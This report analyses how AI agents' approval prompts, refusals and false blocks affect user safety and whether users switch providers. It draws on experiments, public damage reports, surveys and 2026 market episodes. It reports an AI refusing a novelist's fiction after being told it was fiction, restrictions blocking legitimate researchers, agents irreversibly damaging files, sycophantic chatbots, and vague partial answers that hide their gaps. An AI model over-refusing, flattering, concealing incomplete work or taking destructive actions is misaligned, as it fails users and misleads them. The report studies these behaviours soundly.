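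Cutting out the harmless prompts didn't improve people's judgement. Those who saw 10 prompts, of which only 3 were for actions they had requested, approved 46% of the unwanted ones. Those who saw all 18 approved 40%. If fatigue had been the main problem in this experiment, the group with fewer prompts should have done better. (Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so this says little about a programmer on the hundredth prompt of the day.)

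User-written rules gave the weakest protection, stopping about 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, after statistical adjustment. The 40% in the table already counts actions that "never" rules blocked automatically, so the shortfall can't be explained by stricter participants ruling out an action in advance and leaving more permissive ones to answer the prompts. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they had taken care of safety, though the experiment doesn't test that. Participants reported feeling equally in control under all three systems.

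Yan added participants to the rules group late in the study, without random assignment. The result held without them, but the group then had only 16 people. The group's shortfall against the model-assisted group was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What public reports of damage add

None of these experiments put participants' own files at risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines how agents damage real files by analyzing 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from issue trackers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of software flaws. In 158 cases, someone suffered confirmed harm. The others were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody was known to have exploited.

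The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, used an agent to label the full set, then checked its work. They identified user review as a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. A report could have more than one cause, and the software around the model (218 reports) and the model's own mistakes (168) were both more common factors than user review.

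Automatic approval therefore played a part in 28% of the reports. How strongly this counts against turning prompts off depends on how common automatic approval is. If about a quarter of all sessions run without prompts, as in Claude Code in mid-2026, then 28% is roughly what one would see if prompts made no difference. The comparison is crude, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and many leave out how the user had set up the agent. People may also be less keen to post about a disaster that they approved by hand. The reports show that working without prompts can end badly, but not how much safer it is to work with them.

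These cases also show the damage a single click can cause. Among the cases where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully reversed, and 42% of cases involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

### Why people approve almost everything

The most charitable explanation for why people approve prompts without reading them is that approval is nearly always the right answer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People who see an agent improve have good reason to trust it more, which can justify reading fewer prompts. But nobody who read the testers' dangerous command would have had reason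 to approve it. Growing trust may therefore explain why people approve the few harmful commands without reading them.

If people skip prompts to save effort, the explanation Herley would favour, we would expect similar behaviour, but also that people read more when more is at stake. The evidence on that is mixed. Practitioners say they are more careful with deletions, and 30.8% say they are more careful at work than on personal projects, but the developers on safety-critical systems reported the opposite. Their employers may have other protections that make each prompt less important, in which case skipping it could still be rational.

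Habituation explains the drop from 17% to 5% if the testers who saw the command late were otherwise like those who saw it early. It could also explain part of the low starting rate, since professional testers may well have used coding agents before and already been in the habit of clicking through prompts. Habituation is dangerous because, unlike economy of effort, it would leave people approving on reflex even when the stakes rise.

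Uninformative prompts are the weakest explanation for the experiment's results, since anyone who looked at the command could see it was dangerous. They are still a real problem, and they matter more for people who do try to read them. In one example from the damage reports, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about that editing program in future, a much larger permission than the task needed. Developers who habitually inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets. They may just be more careful, though the comparison also gives them something concrete to check.

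The most likely explanation combines these. People learn early that prompts are almost always harmless, reasonably stop reading most of them, and then don't start again when one is different. If so, neither clearer wording nor fewer prompts will do much alone, because clearer wording doesn't help someone who isn't reading, and Yan's participants did no better with fewer prompts. An agent would have to ask rarely, about consequences the user understands, and when the user is already making a decision.

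The paper with the damage reports also presents a system of this kind. It holds an agent's file changes in a temporary layer and shows the user a list of them at the end, interrupting earlier only for access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed less input from the user, and the agent succeeded just as often. A benchmark can't show whether people would read the final list more carefully than they read prompts.

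Another approach is to predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an agent share in various imagined situations. Their choices were consistent enough for a model to predict 85.1% of them. But participants often granted too much or too little, and a system that copies their decisions would repeat those mistakes. A system trained on clicks on real prompts would infer that users want almost everything approved, which *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against.

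Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that they often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that was hard to inspect or control. This is a problem for providers that rely mainly on prompts to restrict their agents, because users who catch few dangerous commands lose little protection by switching to a product that never asks. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted automatic review because permission fatigue was already pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

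## What refusals and false blocks cost a provider

Users who tire of approval prompts can usually turn them off and keep the product, but they can rarely turn off refusals. When an agent declines a request, the user has to reword it, give up or try another provider. Refusals are therefore a more direct reason to leave than prompts are, though it is much easier to show that people dislike refusals than that they leave because of them. Most of the evidence also comes from chatbots. Refusals probably hurt providers of agents more, because a refusal halfway through a job can waste the work already done, whereas a refused question wastes a few seconds.

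### Three things users call censorship

People who complain that an AI product is censored may mean any of three things. The product may have correctly refused a harmful request, such as one for a phishing email. This annoys the person who asked, but a provider can't win that person back without giving up the protection. The product may have refused a harmless request, which is a false block. A false block protects nobody, so the provider would remove it if it could tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Or the complaint may be about tone, since a lecture or a hint of suspicion can irritate people even when they get what they asked for.

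*I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026) describes a false block and an irritating tone. Grush, a technology journalist who also writes fiction, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, and kept refusing after he explained that the story was fiction. When he entered the same prompts in a new conversation, it helped without comment. At other times Claude did what he asked but added cautionary "honest notes".

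Chatbots often sound moralising when they refuse. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed the language of refusals and found that they tend to open with an apology and then make the matter sound more serious. A user with an innocent request could easily hear that as an accusation.

### Why an accurate filter still blocks mostly harmless requests

Suppose an agent receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. The filter then blocks 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. About 91% of its blocks are mistakes, even though it classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

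The result depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. In every row below, the filter catches 95% of them.

| Harmful requests | Harmless requests blocked by mistake | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99% |

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the provider wants nine out of ten blocks to be correct, the filter can block only about 1 harmless request in 9,500.

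A false block also becomes more likely as a task gets longer if the filter checks each of an agent's actions separately. With a 0.1% chance of a false block on each action, a job of 100 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one interruption. At 1% per action, the chance is 63%.

The filter can still be worth using. If each harmful request would do $10,000 of damage and each false block wastes $5 of someone's time, the filter prevents $950,000 of damage at a cost of about $5,000. But the provider's customers bear that cost, while many of the people the filter protects are not customers.

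In real use, models also seem to refuse many harmless requests. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers. Models refused on ethical grounds in 2,655 cases, and in 70% of these OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag the prompt as unsafe. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful prompts, so 70% is only a rough guide to the share of false blocks.

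Models can refuse specialists much more often. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts of varying risk, including some written as legitimate research requests. Three models refused more than half of the legitimate ones. Across all the prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models, including Amazon's Nova Pro, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. A biologist whose request is refused by one model can therefore often get an answer from another.

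### How much people dislike being refused

In Pasch's data, which cover nearly 50,000 comparisons, ethical refusals won 8% of votes, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, refusals won only 4%. Refusals in which a model said it was unable to do something, for instance because it had no access to current prices, won 16%.

Voters disliked refusals in general, not just false blocks. Refusals won 11% of votes when the moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't, a small difference given that many of the flagged requests probably deserved a refusal. The votes come only from people who wanted an answer, not from potential victims. A provider that used such votes to decide what to refuse would remove correct refusals along with false blocks.

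The way a model refuses matters too. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people each rated eight chatbot responses on seven-point scales. Participants read a neutral question together with a motive for asking it. For example, the question of how companies prevent network intrusions came with the motive of either an IT specialist or someone planning a break-in. Full answers averaged 5.52 for satisfaction, 5.49 for willingness to use the chatbot again and 2.30 for frustration. The table shows how the scores for other responses differed from these.

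| Response | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal that offers a safer topic | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Flat refusals lower user satisfaction. Giving a reason recovers about a fifth of the loss, and giving a partial answer recovers about three-fifths. Politeness helps, but less than giving users at least some of what they asked for.

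The motive participants were assigned barely affected how they judged the responses overall. Those playing someone with bad intentions also preferred full answers and rated them as more ethically appropriate than refusals. They were only playing a role, and the questions looked innocent, so they may have seen little harm in answering. Still, relying on users to appreciate a correct refusal would be unwise.

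Explanations also stop raising satisfaction when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each had 18 exchanges with a system that refused never, occasionally or often. The system refused because it lacked knowledge, not for safety reasons. Giving a reason made people more satisfied when refusals were occasional, but had no effect when they were frequent. A well-written explanation may therefore satisfy someone who meets a refusal once a month, but probably not a biologist who meets one every few minutes.

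Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusing makes a system look more careful, so that people trust its other answers more. Participants rated a system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused.

### Whether refused users leave

Changing products takes more effort than casting a vote or giving a rating. The inconsistency that Grush ran into makes it possible to measure what people do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched public chatbot logs for nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and measured whether the user sent another message. Since chance largely decides which users get the refusal, any difference in what they do next is probably due to the refusal.

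The logs gave reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who carried on by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17 points, and was 13 and 10 points for the next two versions.

A simple comparison of refused and answered users would have exaggerated the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. With Koala, a small open model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue. After Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

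These are old models, and the people in the logs were mostly enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev also measured behavior only within one conversation, so a user who stopped may have returned the next day. Users who continue aren't necessarily satisfied either. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

For a typical user, the total effect is likely to be small. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the responses in Pasch's data. Even if each had the largest effect Kireyev found, refusals would cut short only about 1 conversation in 220. This figure is very rough because the two datasets cover different users and prompts. The loss is concentrated among people whose work repeatedly triggers the filter, such as biologists and security researchers, who would have little use for a product that refuses half their requests.

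Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the market in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, which uses votes from the same website as Pasch, by then called LMArena, to model which prompts people send and which models they prefer. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares but refused more, so weaker open-source models could compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same rules, the proprietary ones could gain share. This suggests that providers lose customers over refusals mainly because a rival will answer.

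### Backlash in 2026

Anthropic faced a backlash in June 2026 over restrictions on its model Claude Fable 5, including limits on AI research. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company designed the restrictions to keep out Chinese AI laboratories, but that the fiercest backlash came from Western researchers. Anthropic soon backed down (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*).

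The researchers' problem differed from Grush's. A better filter would not misread a short story, but a rule against certain kinds of AI research stops legitimate researchers even when the filter works perfectly, because their requests look the same as those of the people the rule is meant to stop. Researchers are also influential, so Anthropic may have worried about its reputation with them as much as about their subscriptions.

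Complaints rose, but neither the backlash nor Anthropic's retreat is evidence that people used Fable 5 less. The complaints about tighter filters in Google's Gemini that August aren't evidence of lower use either. Angry users may cancel, or they may complain because they intend to stay.

Grush had been thinking of leaving Claude for Gemini, which was better value, but had stayed because Claude was better at following long conversations. The refusals gave him another reason to leave, but product quality still mattered to his choice. His article included a reader poll in which 36% of 168 votes were for Claude having become "way too preachy" and 39% were for having had no problems. Readers who click on an article about Claude getting worse are probably unhappier than most, so the 36% is likely too high for users in general.

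*5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude* (Adorno, 2026) also lists lecturing, along with usage limits, weak image and video features, and an invisible watermark in generated text. Some users announced on social media that they were cancelling over the watermark, which doesn't restrict what they can do with the product. A user who leaves after a refusal may have had several other reasons, and a count of cancellations wouldn't show which ones mattered.

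### Users don't simply want the most compliant product

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether people enjoy flattery from a chatbot, as they should if they always prefer the most agreeable assistant. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one told to be more sycophantic, meaning more flattering and more supportive of the user's view.

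In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. For the more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. People found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and they were slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this last effect is weak. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

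The chatbot that participants preferred also flattered them, so the experiment doesn't show that people want a blunt one. Current models may already be about as flattering as users like. Flattery is also different from compliance, so someone who dislikes empty praise may still want an agent that never refuses. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a provider can always gain users by making its product more agreeable. Participants seem to have wanted useful advice, and a chatbot that mostly repeats their own view offers less of it.

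A refusal offers even less, which may be why people dislike refusals so much. Nahar and colleagues found that participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate.

People who depend on the answers may feel differently. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven AI chat products in late 2025 and asked what frustrated them most. Fabricated answers made up the largest share of the 170 stated frustrations, at 22.4%, and content restrictions were second, at 15.3%. A false answer had no consequences for participants in the experiment, but in real use it can ruin a report or break a program, and users often discover the error only after relying on it.

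The survey reached people mainly through Reddit and professional networks, so most respondents were heavy users. Some had chosen Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, for its content policy. Even in this sample, about 85% of the stated frustrations were about something other than restrictions. A restricted agent could therefore be more attractive than a permissive one that makes more mistakes, at least to people whose requests it seldom refuses.

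### What providers can do instead of refusing

For a provider, the least damaging alternative to refusing is to answer in part. Zheng and colleagues' results make partial answers look very attractive, but the responses they tested were "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and gave no sign that anything was missing. Some participants may have preferred them because they didn't realise they had been refused. This is mildly deceptive in a chatbot and could be dangerous in an agent. A user who asks an agent to secure a server would be better off with a refusal than with work that looks finished but isn't.

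An agent could instead do the safe part of a job and list what it left out. Pasch's data suggest that being open about limits needn't greatly reduce user approval. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of votes against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for outright refusals. Part of that gap may exist because models attempt the milder requests and refuse the worse ones. Partial answers are also somewhat less safe than refusals, since an attacker can collect the pieces over several conversations. And providers would have to change how they train their models. Zheng and colleagues found that the scoring models used in training often ranked partial answers last.

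A provider can also pass any request that sets off the filter to a less capable model. In the example with 100,000 requests, the 999 harmless users would get a weaker answer instead of none. The provider has to run a second model, and its customers sometimes get worse work than they paid for. If the provider doesn't tell them about the switch, they may blame themselves or the main model for the poor result. For a researcher comparing models or running experiments, an undisclosed switch could spoil the data, which is arguably worse than a refusal.

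Falling back to a weaker model also works only when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. A weaker model may be unable to find a new flaw in a bank's software, but it can write a convincing scam email. For requests like the scam email, a fallback gives up most of the protection.

With verified access, a provider checks that someone is, for example, a working biologist or security researcher. The base rate of harmful requests should be much lower among the people who pass, so the provider can loosen the filter for them and keep it strict for everyone else. Honest professionals then get the full product. Of the alternatives, this best fits the evidence that refusals do most of their commercial damage among specialists.

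The provider has to pay for verification and keep the personal data safe. Applicants have to wait, perhaps while a permissive rival is available immediately. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers may have no employer to vouch for them. Verification also can't stop an approved user from lending out an account or misusing it, and it does little to reduce false blocks for people outside the professions. If a third of the 999 harmless requests came from people who could get verified, the filter would still block the other 666, including those from novelists, who have no professional licence.

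## How easily users move to another provider

A user whose chatbot refuses a question can paste the question into another chatbot. An agent is harder to replace because the user has usually connected it to files and accounts and taught it how they like to work.

### What a user would have to rebuild

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of economic theory, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) distinguish two kinds of switching costs. A buyer incurs learning costs once for each seller, but incurs transactional costs, such as the trouble of returning rented equipment, at every switch.

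*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists things that make it harder to switch AI providers: chat history, integrations with other software, credentials and access policies for connected tools, and prompts a company has tuned to one model.

Users can now move their chat history and memory (the facts and preferences an assistant has stored about them) fairly easily. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to upload a full archive of conversations from ChatGPT or Claude. To move the memory, the user asks the old assistant to write out what it knows and pastes the answer into Gemini. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises to transfer memory "in under a minute", but Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal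 details unrelated to work. Users still have to transfer the data themselves. *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), by DTI, a group that promotes data transfer between services, notes that companies rarely send data directly to each other, although European data protection law requires it.

These imports move text about the user, and neither company's instructions mention tool connections or permissions. Someone who changes agents has to log in again to their email, calendar and code repository, and decide again what the agent may do in each. Claude Code users who have written standing permission rules would start again with frequent permission prompts if they switched to another restricted agent. An agent that never asks for permission doesn't need such rules, so losing them deters users only from switching to other restricted agents.

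Habit and familiarity are harder to move to another provider. For *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten people keep a diary of their AI use for four days and then interviewed them. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining themselves to another didn't seem worth the effort. One of them, a wildlife photographer, said that Gemini knew he was crazy about birds, while "Claude would just think I'm a weirdo". *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* predicts that switching will get harder as people confide in one assistant for years, which is plausible but not yet shown.

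Agents might also make moving easier by doing the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when customers stay only because migration is a lot of work, agents will remove that obstacle by converting the data and testing the new connections. The user would still have to grant access to each account, and a company would have to approve the new supplier.

### How much friction a switching cost can cover

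In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, two identical firms sell to one buyer over two periods. Serving the buyer in the second period costs either firm c, and the buyer would lose s by switching. The rival can't profitably charge less than c, so the firm that won the buyer in the first period can charge just under c + s and keep the buyer.

Friction reduces the same margin. If a restricted agent wastes f more of the user's time and patience than its rival does, its provider can charge only c + s − f. The provider can still keep the user without making a loss as long as f is smaller than s, but more friction leaves less room to raise the price.

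Suppose switching to a permissive agent takes three hours of reconnecting tools and rebuilding settings, and saves the user five minutes a week. The user would need 36 weeks to recover the time spent switching, so many wouldn't bother. If switching saves five minutes every working day, the user recovers that time in about seven weeks. The effort of switching can therefore keep users from leaving over an occasional false block, but it is much less effective at keeping users who are delayed every day.

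The protection also covers only existing customers. In the model, both firms sell below cost in the first period to win a buyer they can charge more later. Someone choosing their first agent can pick the permissive one without having to rebuild anything. Farrell and Klemperer add that a firm with many locked-in customers often prefers to keep its price high rather than cut it to win new ones, which leaves room for small entrants. A small permissive provider could survive on first-time users even if hardly anyone left the market leader.

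The difficulty of switching protects permissive incumbents in the same way. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) argues that safety rankings are little use to people who would lose everything their current chatbot knows about them by moving to a safer one.

### Two surveys of how many assistants people use

Surveys of chatbot users give different impressions of how attached people are to one product. In late 2025, Awan and colleagues found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 52.9% had used at least three. They concluded that switching costs were negligible. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. About four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% split their tasks between platforms.

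People in the two samples used almost the same number of assistants on average. Zou's figures for the past month add up to 2.9 per person, compared with 2.83 over six months in the earlier survey. The 43% comes from a stricter measure, the share of people who named at least two different platforms when Zou asked which one they mainly used for each of six kinds of task. By this measure, most people rely on one assistant, though they try several.

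| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% |

ChatGPT leads Gemini by 8 percentage points in use but by 33 as people's main assistant. This could be because of habit or because people think ChatGPT is better, and the survey can't separate the two.

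Claude is the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39% and far above Claude's 7% overall. Evidently, many people will use a separate product for one kind of work if they think it does that work better. They could similarly use a permissive agent just for the tasks that other agents refuse.

Zou's survey is the better guide to ordinary users. Awan and colleagues surveyed volunteers who were mostly heavy users (79.5% used AI daily or almost daily), and they added two assistants to the questionnaire partway through. Zou, who works at the company Profound, weighted her sample to match American AI users by age and education. But she recruited from an online panel, whose members may be more willing than most people to try new software, and only about 140 respondents used Claude as their main assistant.

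Both surveys asked about chat assistants. An agent with access to someone's files and accounts takes longer to set up, so the results probably overstate how easily people would move between agents. But agents are most established in coding, and people who mainly use Claude were the most likely to split their tasks (51%, compared with 38% of those who mainly use Gemini).

### Why people choose an assistant

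Awan and colleagues asked users to rate, from 1 to 5, nine reasons for choosing each product. Grok users rated content policy highest, with an average of 3.69. But only 26 people rated Grok, so the true average could easily be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.2.

ChatGPT users rated its interface highest (4.06), and DeepSeek users rated word of mouth highest (4.02). Claude users rated its suitability for work (3.84) just above the quality of its answers (3.80). Grok's satisfaction score was 3.50, compared with about 3.8 for these three products. A permissive policy can attract some people, but it doesn't seem to make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the product.

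Most people who use Grok don't make it their main assistant. In Zou's survey, about 20% of respondents had used it in the past month, but fewer than 2% relied on it most. Other small assistants show a similar gap, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people save Grok for requests other assistants refuse. It does show that people can start using a more permissive product without giving up the one they had.

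The product people start with also seems to matter. ChatGPT users who had started with it rated their satisfaction at 4.16 on a five-point scale, while those who came to it from a rival rated theirs at 2.82. Awan and colleagues think first experiences set people's expectations. This fits the interviews by Pyo and colleagues, in which early impressions kept shaping some people's choices. But selection could also produce the gap, because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it and so never rated it, while people who started elsewhere may keep it only as a backup. The comparison was exploratory and included 100 people in one group and 39 in the other.

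If first impressions last, a restricted provider has a strong reason to reach people before a permissive one does. It also has a reason to avoid false blocks in the first few sessions, when users have little to lose by leaving.

Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper plan, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. On a $20 plan, that rise is $5 a month, or the value of five minutes at $60 an hour. A restriction that wasted five minutes a month would almost certainly drive fewer subscribers to a competitor than the price rise would, because lost minutes are easier to overlook than a higher bill. People also tend to say they will leave more often than they actually do.

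### When a refused task goes elsewhere

A user who has more than one agent can send a refused task to the second without cancelling the first. Economists distinguish the cost of changing suppliers from the cost of using several at once, which Farrell and Klemperer call a shopping cost. A user will send a refused task elsewhere if it is worth more to them than the trouble of setting it up there. If the task is worth $50 and the setup takes ten minutes, or $10 of the user's time, sending it to a rival makes sense even if moving everything would cost hundreds of dollars. Once the second agent is running, leaving the first saves only its subscription fee. The second agent is often free. In a survey by Awan and colleagues, 21 of 27 Grok users were on its free plan.

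The effort of using a second provider depends on the task. To get a scam email written, the user only has to enter a prompt. A programmer can point a second coding agent at a folder on the same computer within minutes. But if the task requires a company's customer database, the user first has to get the second agent connected to it, and may not have the authority to do so.

In an illustrative case, a provider has 100,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month and make 200 requests each. Of these 20 million requests, 2,000 are harmful to other people. The provider's filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which comes to 1,900 correct blocks and about 20,000 false ones. If 1 block in 100 leads to a cancellation, the provider loses 219 subscribers and $4,380 a month, or about 0.2% of its revenue. (If this continued for a year and nobody replaced the lost subscribers,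 the total would be about 2.6%.)

How much harm the filter prevents depends on what the users behind the 1,900 correct blocks do next.

| Share who try a permissive rival | Chance that the rival does the task | Harmful tasks prevented, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 1,900 |
| 43% | 100% | 1,083 |
| 80% | 50% | 1,140 |
| 80% | 100% | 380 |
| 95% | 95% | 185 |

The provider sees the same 1,900 blocks and loses the same revenue in every row, so it can't tell from its own records whether the filter prevents nearly all the harm or less than a tenth of it. The 43% in the second row is the share of people in Zou's survey who already split tasks, but someone determined to commit fraud would probably try harder than the average user.

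In the third row, the restriction still prevents more than half of the harm, even though most users try to get around it, because the permissive agent manages only half of the tasks. Besides being capable, a rival needs enough computing power to take in new customers. Taboga reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity.

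Honest users mostly benefit from being able to go elsewhere. The 20,000 false blocks do less damage if people can finish the work with another agent, and those people have less reason to cancel. Multi-homing therefore means a provider loses fewer customers by keeping a restriction, but the restriction also protects potential victims less.

Using a second agent can also weaken restrictions that protect the user. A programmer who keeps one agent in a sandbox but gives another full access to the same computer leaves the files exposed to the second agent. The sandbox still limits the damage from the first agent's mistakes, but the programmer will probably give the riskiest jobs to the second.

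The provider's losses may also grow with time. A user who tries a rival for one refused task learns how to use it, and having to learn a new product was what had kept them from switching. They may then notice that the rival is cheaper or better at something else. If the provider charges by use instead of a flat fee, it loses revenue with every task the user takes elsewhere.

### How to measure the leakage

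No one has published a figure for how often people take a refused task to another provider. Zou asked where users would turn if their main assistant was unavailable, but her paper doesn't report what share chose each alternative. An outage also differs from a refusal. It affects every task and every user, and the obvious replacement is another mainstream assistant, whereas a user whose task was refused needs a product with different rules.

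Companies have detailed records of activity in their own products but can't see what users do in a competitor's. The best evidence would come from a panel of people who agreed to have their activity recorded across several agents. Researchers could then extend Kireyev's comparison of users who got a refusal and users who got an answer beyond a single conversation. They would need to know whether the user tried a rival, whether the rival did the task, and whether the user then kept the first subscription.

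The comparison group, users who got an answer, is essential because some people consult a second model anyway. Four of the ten participants in the diary study by Pyo and colleagues checked one model's answers with another. If 30% of users who are refused take the request to a rival within an hour, but so do 10% of those who get an answer, the refusal accounts for only 20 of the 30 percentage points.

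Switching would be easiest to study with harmless requests near the edge of a provider's rules, since the provider could ethically refuse some at random and answer the rest. That would show how readily honest users go elsewhere. To study people with harmful intentions, researchers would have to rely on cases where several providers compared their records of the same fraud or attack. Services that route requests to many companies' models could also check whether a refused prompt is soon sent to another model, although their customers are mostly developers.

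### Why firms move more slowly

An individual can add a second agent in an evening, but switching is harder for a firm, which may have hundreds of employees using connections that its administrators configured. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies also need documented data handling, audits and a supplier they can hold liable. Even a capable downloaded model provides none of these. Permissiveness can also count against a supplier. Moonshot AI acknowledges that Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, which would be hard to justify to a compliance department.

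Employees often don't choose the product they use. In Zou's survey, an employer or school paid for 72% of paid Copilot plans, compared with 21% of paid ChatGPT plans. An employee who finds Copilot too restrictive can complain or use a personal account, but can't move the company's contract to another provider. Google also excludes work and school accounts from its import feature, while Anthropic includes its team and enterprise plans.

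Firms use several suppliers. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in which most organisations ran several models at once. But the firm decides which agents can reach its systems. An administrator who approves two restricted agents gives employees a choice of products but no way around the restrictions. Users are therefore less likely to take a refused task to a more permissive provider if it needs company data than if they can do it on a personal laptop.

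A large enough price difference can overcome these obstacles. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on an agent and moving to another would cost $300,000. If the new agent is 20% cheaper, the firm would need 15 months to recover the cost of moving, by which time prices and products will probably have changed. If it is 80% cheaper, the firm would recover the cost in less than four months. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

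Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, show a similar shift. Closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 62% of its traffic in January 2026 but 23% in July. Their weekly traffic still almost tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Developers as a group sent most of their additional work to other models without cutting back on those from the four laboratories. OpenRouter makes changing models unusually easy, so firms whose systems are more closely tied to one provider probably moved less.

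## Two market episodes in 2026: the Claude surge and OpenClaw

Millions of people signed up for Claude in early March 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on how the US military could use it. A few weeks earlier, OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can act on its user's accounts and computer with very few limits, had become one of the most talked-about pieces of software in the world. Both episodes show revealed preference, meaning what people choose rather than what they say they would choose. Taken at face value, the Claude sign-ups suggest that people reward a company for restraint, but OpenClaw's popularity suggests that they will happily do without it.

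### The Pentagon dispute

Until then, Anthropic had been the only one of its peers approved for classified military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not give up two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

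- **27 February (Friday):** The Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to replace it in classified systems.
- **28 February:** Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store.
- **2 March:** Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that his company's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".
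- **5 March:** The Pentagon announced that it had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, under a rule meant for threats from foreign adversaries. Amodei said Anthropic would challenge this in court.

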